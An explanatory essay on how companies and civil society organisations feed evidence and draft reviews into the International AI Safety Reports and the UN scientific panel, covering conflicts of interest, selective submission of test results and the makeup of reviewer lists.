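# Evidence from companies and civil society in international AI safety reports

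## How outside evidence enters a scientific assessment

International AI safety reports summarise for governments what researchers know about the abilities and risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each is an evidence synthesis, a document in which experts gather existing studies on a question, judge them and state what they show together. An assessment body is an organisation or panel that produces such a document for governments. The best known in AI are the team behind the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments started after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the scientific panel that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025. Both need evidence from outside universities. Companies build the most advanced systems and hold much of the data about them. Civil society organisations do some of the testing and collect reports of harm. These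 are non-governmental, non-commercial groups such as charities, campaign groups, think tanks and professional academies.

Governments commission evidence syntheses because nobody in a ministry can read all the literature and a single study rarely settles a policy question. More than two million academic papers appear every year, according to *Evidence synthesis for policy* (2018), a statement of principles by the Royal Society and the Academy of Medical Sciences. The most thorough kind of synthesis is the systematic review, which aims to cover all the relevant evidence and can take many months. In an emergency, officials rely on less thorough syntheses. When an earthquake cut the power at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the British government convened regulators, industry and academics and used what they knew to advise Britons in Japan. Working quickly raises the risk of bias, but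 the two academies think a synthesis that is 80% complete before a decision can be worth considerably more than a fuller one the day after.

AI assessments tend to be quick. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that a climate assessment usually takes five to seven years. The AI safety report comes out about once a year.

### What the labels on a document mean

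In peer review, an academic journal's editor asks other specialists to look for errors in a paper before the journal publishes it. The specialists can ask for changes or advise rejection. A preprint is a research paper released before peer review. Grey literature means reports that companies, charities, governments and others publish outside academic journals. It includes system cards, in which developers report on the tests, abilities and risks of AI models they release.

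A reader can learn from these labels what checking a document has had, but not whether it is right. A careful system card can easily be more reliable than a careless journal article. The Royal Society also notes that researchers are less likely to write up and publish null or negative findings, so a synthesis that draws only on journals will miss some of them.

A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias a person's or organisation's judgement of the evidence. A developer that tests its own product has one. A campaign group whose donors expect alarming results might also have one, as might an academic whose laboratory depends on company grants. A conflict of interest is only a reason to check the evidence more carefully.

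Scientific committees usually ask their members to declare interests, but they differ in how openly they handle the declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compare three committees' practices in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The European Medicines Agency puts members' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, while the UN's climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. These declarations cover committee members, but the studies they read have sponsors too. Tucker and colleagues argue that a panel's independence also depends on whose evidence it admits and how it takes the source of that evidence into account.

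### Five routes

A company or civil society group can affect a synthesis by publishing work that the writers cite, submitting evidence, reviewing drafts, advising, or supplying authors.

**Citation** requires no contact with the assessment body. The organisation publishes a system card, a dataset or a preprint, and the writers find it. The organisation decides what the document contains and when it appears, but not whether the writers use it or how they interpret it. Citation can still give an organisation strong influence in AI, where independent studies are scarce. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel criticises safety testing by developers while resting its own claims about AI capabilities heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence".

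**Evidence submission** means that an outside organisation sends data, studies or case reports to the assessment body, usually after a public call. This can bring in material that no search would have found, but the contributor alone chooses what to send and so influences what evidence the writers see. The order of work matters because writers who already know the published record can notice when a contribution doesn't fit it. The Oxford Martin Restatements, reviews of the science behind disputed policy questions such as bovine tuberculosis, start from the peer-reviewed literature and only then consult industry, campaigners, academics and government.

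In **draft review**, outside experts or organisations comment on a text already written. A reviewer can correct an error, dispute a sentence or point to a missing study, but by then the writers have settled the questions and the outline. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of review. Subject specialists read early drafts, and then a consolidated draft goes to an international advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". So a company can object to how the draft describes its models, but the writers don't have to change the description.

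**Advising** can start earlier, and it mainly influences scope. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the same series, thanked the advisory panel for first shaping what the report would cover and later commenting on the full draft. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group held Japan's seat on that panel. If advisers persuade the writers not to cover a risk, even good evidence on that risk goes unread. Advisers do not necessarily have a vote on the findings, however, and in 2026 the panel gave "technical feedback only".

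**Authorship** gives the most control over conclusions, because authors choose the studies, decide how much each should count and write the text that ministers read. The 2026 safety report's writers include staff of SaferAI and Apollo Research, which both work on AI safety, and of the think tank Demos. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so neither company formally has a seat. Members may still bring their employers' assumptions, but each is only one of forty people on the panel.

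The same organisation can contribute by several routes at once. SaferAI supplied a chapter lead for the 2026 safety report and is also listed among its civil society reviewers. Authors control the wording and can give a study whatever weight the evidence supports, but they cannot use a test result that a company has not disclosed.

### Why AI strains the usual rules

Official scientific assessments have typically relied on peer-reviewed papers and data from member states. Pouget and colleagues explain that this works badly for advanced AI because important research often appears outside peer review and companies own much of the most current data.

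AI can advance faster than peer review. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A paper that spent that period in peer review would have described systems no longer in use by the time it was published. Researchers therefore post preprints, and assessment bodies cite them. In 2024, Bengio acknowledged that not all the interim report's sources were peer-reviewed, and listed six signs of a high-quality source, such as a clear account of methods and a fair discussion of objections. These signs are sensible, but none concerns who paid for the work or whether anyone else can see the data.

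Access to evidence is the harder problem. According to the United Nations panel, private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists what these companies have that outsiders lack, including the models themselves, the training data, internal documentation and logs of how people use the systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers also know what safety problems came up during development. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that criminals and states already misuse AI systems, so a developer may withhold details that would help someone break its safeguards.

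Outsiders can produce some evidence of their own. A charity can put questions to a public chatbot and count the bad answers, but it can't train a comparable model to find out where the bad answers come from, since that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even asking the questions may lead to a ban or legal action, because companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such research.

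In practice, assessment bodies accept evidence that lacks peer review or comes from an interested party. If they refused it, they would have little to tell governments about current systems, and governments would have to act on limited information or wait while the systems spread. Pouget and colleagues suggest passing company data through trusted intermediaries, which could filter, combine and anonymise it before publication. This would help with confidentiality but would not by itself reveal what a company had left out.

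### How sound studies can give a wrong answer

Breadth and quality do not guarantee that a synthesis is reliable, though the three properties are easy to confuse. Breadth is how many kinds of source the synthesis admits, quality is how sound each study is, and reliability is how likely the overall conclusion is to be right.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests on one AI model, each with 100 prompts designed to draw out a harmful answer, and runs every test properly. The model gives 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 16 harmful answers in the ten tests. The total is 100 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, a rate of 10%.

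Chance is enough to explain the differences between the tests. If the model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, the number of harmful answers in a 100-prompt test will typically vary by about three in either direction (the square root of 100 × 0.1 × 0.9), and occasionally by about six.

An assessment body now calls for evidence, and the developer submits only the four tests with the lowest counts of harmful answers, which total 26 in 400 prompts, or 6.5%. Submitting only some of the relevant results one holds, chosen for what they show, is called selective submission. Suppose also that a charity, working independently, submits its own sound test, with 11 harmful answers in 100 prompts.

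| Evidence in the synthesis (invented figures) | Harmful answers | Prompts | Rate | Usual 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten of the developer's tests | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| The developer's four best tests | 26 | 400 | 6.5% | 4.1% to 8.9% |
| The four best, plus the charity's test | 37 | 500 | 7.4% | 5.1% to 9.7% |

Every submitted study is sound, but the synthesis is wrong because four of the tests were selected for their results. The margin of error does not reflect this selection, since it accounts only for chance in the prompts. For the four best tests it runs from 4.1% to 8.9%, which excludes the 10% that the full set gives. The charity's test adds breadth and moves the answer in the right direction, but it is not enough to offset the four selected tests.

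Closer reading or peer review of the four tests would not have helped, because they contain no mistakes. The body needed to know that ten tests existed. It could then have asked for the other six, or at least told governments that it had seen only four of the ten. The developer may not feel that it has cheated, because people are good at finding faults in a test that came out badly.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that a few developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. Using simulations and trial submissions, they showed that picking the best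 of several scores raises a developer's rating even if no version is really better. Several of them work for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check their counts, but it doesn't change the statistical effect of picking the highest of many noisy scores. Their main recommendation was to publish every score, with no option to retract.

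Repetition causes the opposite problem. In another invented case, a chatbot gives one user dangerous medical advice and a newspaper reports it. An assessment body then calls for evidence of harm, and fifty organisations write in about the story, some quoting the newspaper and some quoting each other. Because all fifty submissions describe the same incident, they count as one piece of evidence about how often chatbots give such advice. To see this, someone has to trace each submission to its origin and match the date, the system and the person harmed, which is difficult when organisations remove identifying details to protect the user.

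Published work can also make one finding look like three, when a think tank's report and then a preprint repeat a figure from a single system card. Fifty submissions about fifty separate incidents would be much stronger evidence that the problem recurs. Even then, the body could not calculate a rate without knowing how many medical conversations the chatbot had, and that number is in the developer's logs.

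## The 2024 interim AI safety report and its call for evidence

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the AI safety report, published an interim edition and disclosed in a note that he had deliberately kept company representatives out of the process. He also used the note to ask companies and civil society groups for evidence for the full edition. The way governments had set up the project six months earlier partly explains why he excluded companies from the process but still asked for their evidence.

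### The Bletchley mandate

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, told the Bletchley Park summit that his proposal was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate research for governments (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

The UK government published the terms the same day, 2 November 2023, in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The countries at the summit agreed to support a report on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. He would work with a group of leading AI academics, a panel of national representatives would advise him, and the British government would supply the secretariat. The team was to summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed, without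 producing new material or recommending policies.

The rule against new material prevented Bengio's writers from testing a model or surveying its users. Where companies had published nothing, the writers could do little more than report the gap. The mandate also left unclear whether a company's unpublished data would count as "existing research".

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, set out on 1 February 2024 who would make decisions about the report. The chair has the final say on its scope, writers and content, including the wording. The advisory panel, with nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If its members can't agree, the chair decides. The secretariat advises the chair on choosing writers, collates the panel's comments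 and coordinates the resulting edits. It was based in Britain's AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models.

In the UK government press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, ministers described the principles as inspired by IPCC practice. However, representatives of 195 states approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, as Pouget and colleagues explain, whereas no government could remove a sentence from Bengio's report.

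Pouget and colleagues also complained that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) later stated that the chair and the panel had agreed on them. Both accounts could be true, but ministers announced the panel and the principles on the same day, so the panel's members probably had little chance to negotiate.

Giving one scientist the final say made the work fast, and the interim report came fifteen weeks after the principles. It also meant that much depended on what Bengio and his writers considered good evidence.

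### What the principles required of evidence

The UK government accepted from the start that some sources would lack peer review, but its rules required the writers to be "rigorous in citing only high-quality sources" and to acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cited. The rules did not define "high-quality" or include a procedure for receiving outside evidence.

Another principle was transparency about sources and contributors' interests. The interim report printed each contributor's name and employer. An employer is usually the most important interest, but naming it does not disclose shares, consultancy fees or research grants. The July 2025 version of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page likewise lists panel members' job titles but no other interests. The European Medicines Agency sets a higher standard by publishing searchable declarations of interests.

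Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could ask for their view to be noted in a footnote or appendix. One of the 32, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, did so, and Bengio printed his two objections at the back of the interim report under the heading "Differing views". First, Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative". Although the text described the future of AI as open, he thought its language might leave policymakers with the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and that this would weaken the report's effect on them. Second, he wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and which regulatory approaches might help. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

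The second objection had some effect. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), Seoighe said that Irish experts had pressed the point about fundamental rights and that the British team had addressed it in later versions. He added that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group. The full edition of *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) lists her instead as a senior adviser, but in either role an Irish critic took part in the process.

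Neither objection disputed a particular finding or source. Only government nominees had the right to record dissent. A developer that thought the report misdescribed its model had no equivalent right, nor did a charity that thought the writers had overlooked a harm.

### Six criteria and two documents

The interim report supplied the missing definition of a high-quality source. Bengio's six criteria, paraphrased, are originality, engagement with the literature, fair discussion of objections, a clear account of methods, openness about limitations, and influence among scientists. He wrote that high quality would "include" these, so there may be others. He did not explain whether a source had to meet all six, or how to treat one that met only some.

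Two invented documents show how the criteria work. The first is a system card for a new chatbot. The developer sent the chatbot 2,000 requests for dangerous help, and it refused 97% of them. The card describes how staff wrote the requests and states that all were in English. The developer withholds the requests so that nobody can train a model to pass the test. The second document is a charity's case report on twelve people who lost welfare payments after a chatbot misinformed them about the rules. The charity has dated screenshots and letters from the benefits office, and it explains how it found the twelve people.

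| Criterion | Developer's system card | Charity's case report |
|---|---|---|
| Original contribution that advances the field | Yes: nobody else could test the model before release | Doubtful: new facts, but no new method or theory |
| Comprehensive, accurate use of the literature | Weak: a few papers, mostly the company's own | Very weak: the charity had no reason to review it |
| Objections discussed in good faith | Partly | Yes, if it asks whether users misread the answers |
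| Methods described and examined | Partly: the requests are secret | Yes |
| Limitations made clear | Yes: English only | Yes: twelve cases cannot give a rate |
| Influence in the scientific community | Likely, if the model is a leading one | Unlikely |

The charity comes out behind, though nothing in the table suggests that its facts are less reliable than the developer's.

Anyone who writes carefully and honestly can discuss objections, explain methods and admit limitations. The criterion on literature is harder for people outside academia to meet. Academics have years of training in relating their work to existing research, as well as the time and journal subscriptions it requires. If a caseworker has documented twelve lost payments, citing forty papers on chatbot errors would make the account very little more accurate.

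Requiring originality can also exclude useful evidence. If the charity instead repeated the developer's test with 2,000 requests of its own and found that the chatbot refused only 80% of them, its work would be a replication. On a strict reading, that is not an original contribution, but governments would still learn more from it than from either of the other documents.

Influence is the weakest of the six signs of quality because it measures attention more than accuracy. It also takes time to build, so a study published last month can have little of it. Big developers mostly avoid this problem because researchers are quick to read anything published about a leading model. The criterion therefore helps famous laboratories as well as established academics.

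The six criteria omit two checks that matter at least as much, and a document could satisfy all six and fail either one. Somebody needs to confirm that the twelve people exist and that the chatbot's answers caused their losses. Somebody also needs to ask the developer whether it ran other tests and left them out.

The interim report did use company documents as evidence. It states that Claude 3, a model from the developer Anthropic, approached the performance of graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry, citing Anthropic's own paper on the model. The report does note that the questions dated from after the model's initial training, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers. But it introduces the result with the words "research shows", and the only sign in the sentence that Anthropic was the source is the asterisk used to mark company references.

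Bengio seems to have known that the way sources were weighed needed work. In his closing note, he wrote that the next edition should in some cases be more explicit about how compelling a piece of research is, given its methodology. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 kept the six criteria almost word for word but called them "indicators". The new name is fairer, because "criteria" sounds like tests that a source has to pass rather than things to take into account.

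### Why Bengio kept companies out

In the same closing note, Bengio wrote that input had come from the writing group, the senior advisers and the experts needed for particular sections, including "a very limited set of civil society organisations". He had "intentionally excluded" private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest.

The worry was reasonable because governments wanted the report to inform their AI policies, and its wording could cost a developer money. The small team preparing the report for a summit in Seoul also had little time to check what companies told them.

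Bengio gave no separate reason for the limits on civil society, but wrote more generally that the short time available had forced several difficult decisions about procedure. The acknowledgements list five British organisations that gave comments: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the government's own AI Safety Institute. The secretariat seems to have asked nearby organisations because it was short of time.

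Bengio then called for "submissions of evidence from companies and civil society" to inform the full report, arguing that both had knowledge it needed. Companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI capabilities, and they also did research on assessing and reducing risks, which the interim report already cited. Civil society organisations had done work that he called crucial to the field's understanding of risks. He said details of how to submit would follow "in due course" and gave an email address for submissions in the meantime.

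Developers still had a conflict of interest, because they had as much at stake in the full report as in the interim one. But a complete text now existed, so companies would be responding to an account that scientists had already written, much as in the Oxford Martin Restatements. Bengio did not give this as a reason in the note.

### How far the exclusion reached

At least three of the advisory panel's 32 members came from companies. The panel list in Bengio's interim report includes Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer; José Ramón López Portillo of Q Element, nominated by Mexico; and Dominic Ligot of CirroLytix, nominated by the Philippines.

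Panel members could influence the text. The UK government's press release for the interim report, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who held China's seat, as saying that the team had taken up Zeng's major suggestions from the beginning to the final version. It is unknown whether Kitano, López Portillo or Ligot had similar success.

The exclusion stopped companies from sending representatives, but governments could still nominate people who worked for companies. Bengio did not mention the panel in his sentence about who had given input. However, none of these three firms built the models at the centre of the report, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, so a panellist from OpenAI or Google would have had a much more direct conflict of interest.

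Pouget and colleagues write that the senior advisers also included people from industry, but the published list has no adviser who held a company post when contributing. The closest case is Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who is listed with a note that she contributed before taking up a role at Meta. The note is a small example of the transparency called for in the principles.

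Civil society played a larger part than the phrase "very limited" suggests. The lead writer, Daniel Privitera, came from the KIRA Center, a think tank. Other writers came from the research group Epoch AI, the Brookings Institution, Mozilla and Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems. Civil society groups could do little more than comment as organisations, but their staff wrote some of the text.

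Governments also have interests, but the rule on conflicts did not apply to them. The panel included officials from the US Department of Commerce and from Turkey's technology ministry. Pouget and colleagues name China and France among the countries that want to build up their own AI industries, and both had nominees. An official whose job is to attract AI investment might want gentler language about risk as much as a company would.

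Despite the exclusion, companies could still influence the report, mainly through the work it cited, because they chose which results to publish. Pouget and colleagues list among the report's limitations that it relied entirely on published sources and could not take in proprietary or classified data, or the views of the public. One of their many co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, had helped write the interim report, so the criticism came partly from within its own writing team, though they caution that not every author agrees with every point.

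Keeping companies out also made it harder for the writers to get the facts right. They had Anthropic's paper on Claude 3, but under Bengio's rule they took no input from anyone at Anthropic who could have told them how the company ran the tests or whether it had run others. A narrower rule might have worked better, letting the writers put factual questions to developers and publish the answers while keeping developers out of the drafting.

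### What became of the call for evidence

The promised details of how to submit evidence do not seem to have been made public. In its press release of 17 May 2024, the UK government promised that the final report would "take on evidence from industry, civil society" and others, but did not explain how to submit it. Trade associations would have been an obvious way to reach companies, but in its notice *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, techUK, Britain's technology trade body, told members only that feedback was welcome. Bengio's blog post introducing the interim report, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, did not mention the call for evidence.

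Official web pages do not provide the missing information. The update log on the government's page for Bengio's interim report runs to October 2025 and lists only the first publication and a link to the report's new website. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the page that hosts the principles, shows one change by July 2025, to the list of panel members. There also seems to be no public list of submissions or account of how the writers used them.

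AI Forum New Zealand, an association whose members include technology firms, reported that it was one of only 80 organisations worldwide invited to contribute to the 2025 report. It called the process confidential and set up a sub-committee of eight to prepare its response. Its account contains at least one error, dating the interim report to July 2024, but the association had no obvious reason to invent the invitation.

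If the account is right, the open call became narrower, or a separate process by invitation ran beside it. In its response, the association broadly supported the report but asked for more on the risks AI poses to Māori and other indigenous peoples, on data governance, and on the combination of AI with technologies such as robotics. Its summary mentions examples of how those risks affect indigenous peoples, but no dataset or test result. Most of this is comment on a draft, not evidence that only companies and charities hold. Such comment can still improve a report, and writers in London and Montreal could easily have missed the point about indigenous peoples.

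The full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, fits this reading. It describes extensive feedback that its experts received from scientists, companies, civil society and policymakers in the months after the Seoul summit, and which "strongly informed" the writing. It lists 33 organisations as reviewers, which leaves more than half of the 80 unaccounted for. But it describes its evidence as material "published before 5 December 2024". On that wording, a company that emailed unpublished test results would have had to publish them before the writers could rely on them.

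The UK government gave a different account on its page for the 2025 report. It wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but also that the writers had considered all feedback from industry and civil society and included it where needed. These statements are consistent only if "influence" means control, because feedback that writers include has influenced the content in the ordinary sense of the word.

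Nobody outside the process can therefore tell how many organisations answered the call of May 2024, what they sent, whether any of it was data, or whether the writers used any of it. It is also unclear whether contributors declared their interests, whether the writers asked what had been held back, and how they decided which points to accept. As a result, no one can say whether inviting companies and charities made the conclusions more reliable. The 2025 edition may well be better than the interim one, but its writers also had more time, more colleagues and newer research.

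Ireland's dissent is easier to follow, because Bengio printed the objection and Seoighe later described the response. For everyone else, some confidentiality was probably unavoidable, since reviewers of an unfinished draft normally promise not to discuss it. Publishing a list of who had sent evidence, with a line on what each submission contained, would not have broken that promise. The UK government's February 2024 principles called for an "open and publicly known" process and allowed an exception only for government secrets.

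## Companies and civil society as reviewers of the 2025 and 2026 reports

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report. The full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published eight months later in January 2025, lists 14 companies among its reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as 19 civil society organisations. The February 2026 edition lists 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Almost all of these organisations' known contributions were comments on drafts.

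### From first draft to final text

Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and a team of more than 30 people wrote the report. Companies and civil society groups joined only in the second of two review rounds, after outside specialists had read the early drafts. They received the consolidated draft, as did the advisory panel and the senior advisers. The writers then decided which comments to accept.

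The 2026 report, published on 3 February 2026, relied on evidence published before December 2025. A company that disputed a finding late in the process therefore had little or no time to publish evidence for its position.

Less is known about the 2025 review. The UK government says only that the secretariat organised it and that the chair and writers considered all the feedback. Its principles of February 2024 set out how the advisory panel should comment but do not mention reviewers from companies or civil society. The procedures in them covered only the first report, and the government was supposed to review and update them before any later one. By July 2025 it had changed only the list of panel members, so the 2026 review may have had no published rules beyond a few lines in the report itself.

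An organisation that reviews a draft responds to what the writers have already written, whereas one that submits evidence starts from what it knows. This makes review more focused, and a company can't use it to overwhelm the writers with favourable studies. But a reviewer can still choose which mistakes to point out.

Suppose a draft contains ten factual errors about one developer's model. Five make the model look safer than it is and five make it look more dangerous, so they roughly cancel out. The developer notices all ten but corrects only the five that make the model look more dangerous. Those corrections are accurate, and the writers are right to accept them. The final text has half as many errors as the draft, but all of the remaining ones make the model look safer than it is.

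A campaign group might do the same in the other direction, but it seldom knows enough about a model's development to spot such errors. Rival developers have more expertise, but they can't see each other's internal tests either. The writers could partly solve the problem by sending each developer the facts they plan to print about its models and asking it to confirm or correct each one. They have not said whether they did this.

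### Who reviewed the drafts

Most of the 2025 reviewers returned in 2026.

| Reviewers listed | 2025 | 2026 | In both years | Left | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 19 | 30 | 18 | 1 | 12 |
| Companies | 14 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 33 | 48 | 29 | 4 | 19 |

OpenAI is the most important newcomer. It is missing from the 2025 list, even though Bengio opened that edition with a note on early test results from the company's o3 model. Nobody has publicly explained its absence. OpenAI may have declined an invitation or never received one.

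The three companies that left were the image-licensing company Shutterstock, the South African firm Lelapa AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Without Zhipu, the 2026 list has no Chinese company, which is a serious gap because Chinese developers make many of the models that the report discusses. Bengio and colleagues give twelve examples of language systems. Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, LG AI Research and OpenAI, which developed five of them, reviewed the draft. Another five come from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, all Chinese companies that are not on the list. France's Mistral is also missing. If the writers misdescribed a Chinese model, its developer had no formal opportunity to correct them.

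China did have a seat on the 2026 advisory panel, however. Thirty countries nominated panel members for the 2025 edition, but Bengio and colleagues count 29 for 2026, because the United States no longer had a nominee. American input in 2026 therefore came from companies and researchers, while no Chinese company took part.

The lists do not give countries, but going by headquarters or parent company, at least seven of the companies were American in each year. That count excludes the consultancy Deloitte, which took part in 2025 through both its American and British firms. Five British civil society groups appear on both lists: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Royal Society. They made up about a quarter of the civil society list in 2025 and a sixth in 2026. The number of African organisations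 rose from two to at least five, and the newcomers included Digital Umuganda of Rwanda and Qhala of Kenya. South Korea had no reviewers on the 2025 list and two on the 2026 list, LG AI Research and Naver.

By a rough count, 8 of the 14 companies that reviewed the 2025 report built general-purpose models, as did 11 of the 18 that reviewed the 2026 report. The others have different interests. Advai and Harmony Intelligence, for example, sell services for testing or securing AI systems, so they might gain if governments took the risks more seriously, while a developer might prefer milder language. Industry comments may therefore not all have pushed the same way.

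### Doubtful labels

The heading "civil society" includes some organisations that the term does not usually cover. NASSCOM, which joined in 2026, represents India's information technology companies. The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025) calls it an "IT industry body", and Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025) calls it a trade association. Both articles report that it praised India's new AI guidelines for favouring coordination over control. A reader who sees NASSCOM listed beside charities would not guess that it represents an industry.

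AI Forum New Zealand is harder to classify, because its members are not all companies. It named the eight people who prepared its response to the 2025 draft. Four came from companies, including the telecoms firm Spark and the engineering firm Mott MacDonald, and two came from consultancies. One was an academic and one worked for the forum itself. But the forum's main request was for more attention to Māori and other indigenous peoples, which is not a typical corporate request.

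The only civil society reviewer to leave after 2025 was Australia's Temporary AI Expert Group, which the Australian government had appointed to advise it. Its inclusion suggests that "civil society" was partly a label for any reviewer that was not a company.

Counting NASSCOM and the New Zealand forum as industry, and leaving out the Australian group, changes the totals to 17 civil society organisations and 15 industry ones in 2025, and 28 and 20 in 2026. Civil society still outnumbers industry in both years, though only narrowly in 2025. These totals are weak evidence of influence, because one precise comment from OpenAI about how its own model works could change the text more than ten general letters.

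Some of the civil society organisations that reviewed the reports also had staff in the writing group. In 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute each had a staff member there. By 2026, SaferAI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did too, bringing the total to five. No company on the industry list had an employee among the writers. A review by the writers' own colleagues is a weaker check than one by strangers, although it is natural for a small field to supply both writers and reviewers.

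The 2026 edition also thanks 71 "informal reviewers" by name but doesn't list their employers. The group probably includes the specialists who read early drafts. It also includes James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. A reader who looks only at the industry list will conclude that Google commented once, on the consolidated draft, when people who work for it may have seen chapters earlier.

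### Who got an invitation

Neither edition explains how the secretariat or the writers selected the reviewing organisations. If the New Zealand forum was right that 80 organisations received invitations for the 2025 edition, the 47 not on the list may have declined, failed to reply in time, or asked to remain anonymous. A published list of invitations would show whether, for example, Chinese developers declined to take part in 2026 or were not invited.

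Governments on the advisory panel may have suggested reviewers. Israel, Türkiye, Rwanda, New Zealand and Australia all had panel members in both years and civil society groups on both reviewer lists. This would also explain why an adviser to the Australian government counted as a reviewer. But this is only a guess from the pattern, and invitations through the writers' own contacts could have produced a similar one.

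Choosing reviewers by invitation lets the writers approach people with relevant knowledge and avoid reading thousands of form letters. But an organisation unknown to the secretariat can't put itself forward, and those left out may well be the ones whose evidence the writers don't already know.

### Influence without control

Taken literally, the UK government's claim that industry and governments had no influence over the 2025 edition is wrong. The claim is hard to reconcile with the government's own statement that the writers included feedback where needed. In his foreword to that edition, Bengio also thanks the companies and civil society groups for feedback that made the report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been", which means they influenced its content.

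Both editions state that the independent writers had "full discretion" over the content, which is a more defensible claim. The known rules support this claim about control, because Bengio has the final say on wording and reviewers have no vote.

An invented case shows the difference. A draft states that users got past a chatbot's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer sends in three comments:

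1. The study tested a version that the company has since replaced, as its public release notes confirm. The writers check the notes and add the date of the test.
2. "Got past" should read "occasionally got past". The writers are near their deadline, and they agree.
3. The sentence is unfair and should go. The writers refuse.

The company never controlled the text but influenced it twice. The added date made the report more accurate, whereas the word "occasionally" made a 30% failure rate sound smaller. A good review can therefore allow companies some influence. The writers should accept a company's comment when other people can check the evidence for it.

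The writers' discretion is also less useful when only the company has the facts. If the developer replied that its own unpublished retest had found only 5 successes in 100 attempts, the writers could ignore the claim but could not test it. They might leave the sentence unchanged or soften it to be safe.

Outsiders can't tell what kinds of comments the reviewers made. The contents pages of both editions list no annex of comments or replies, and these don't seem to have been published separately, although the UN's climate panel publishes its review comments. The reviewer lists include the names of organisations, but not who commented, on which chapters or how often.

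The editions do not include declarations of interest from reviewers. The UK government's principles called for transparency about the interests of "those contributing to outputs", which could reasonably include reviewers. Readers can infer Meta's main interest from its name, but they cannot tell who funds a think tank that way, and some think tanks working on AI take money from technology companies or from donors with strong views about AI risk.

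The claim that governments had no influence has a similar weakness. Nine staff of Britain's AI Security Institute worked in the 2026 secretariat, alongside five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The panel's nominees also commented on the draft. "No control" would again have been the accurate phrase, since none of this means that a government dictated a finding.

### A narrower report in 2026

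Bengio and the writers limited the second edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note in a footnote that this makes the report narrower than the first edition, which also covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". Those four topics took up nearly 30 pages in 2025.

The tables of contents show that the 2026 edition dropped more than the four topics in the footnote. Of the 13 sections on particular risks in the 2025 edition, six have no counterpart in 2026: those four topics, the gap between countries in AI research and development, and market concentration. The 2026 edition added one section, on risks to human autonomy, for a total of eight.

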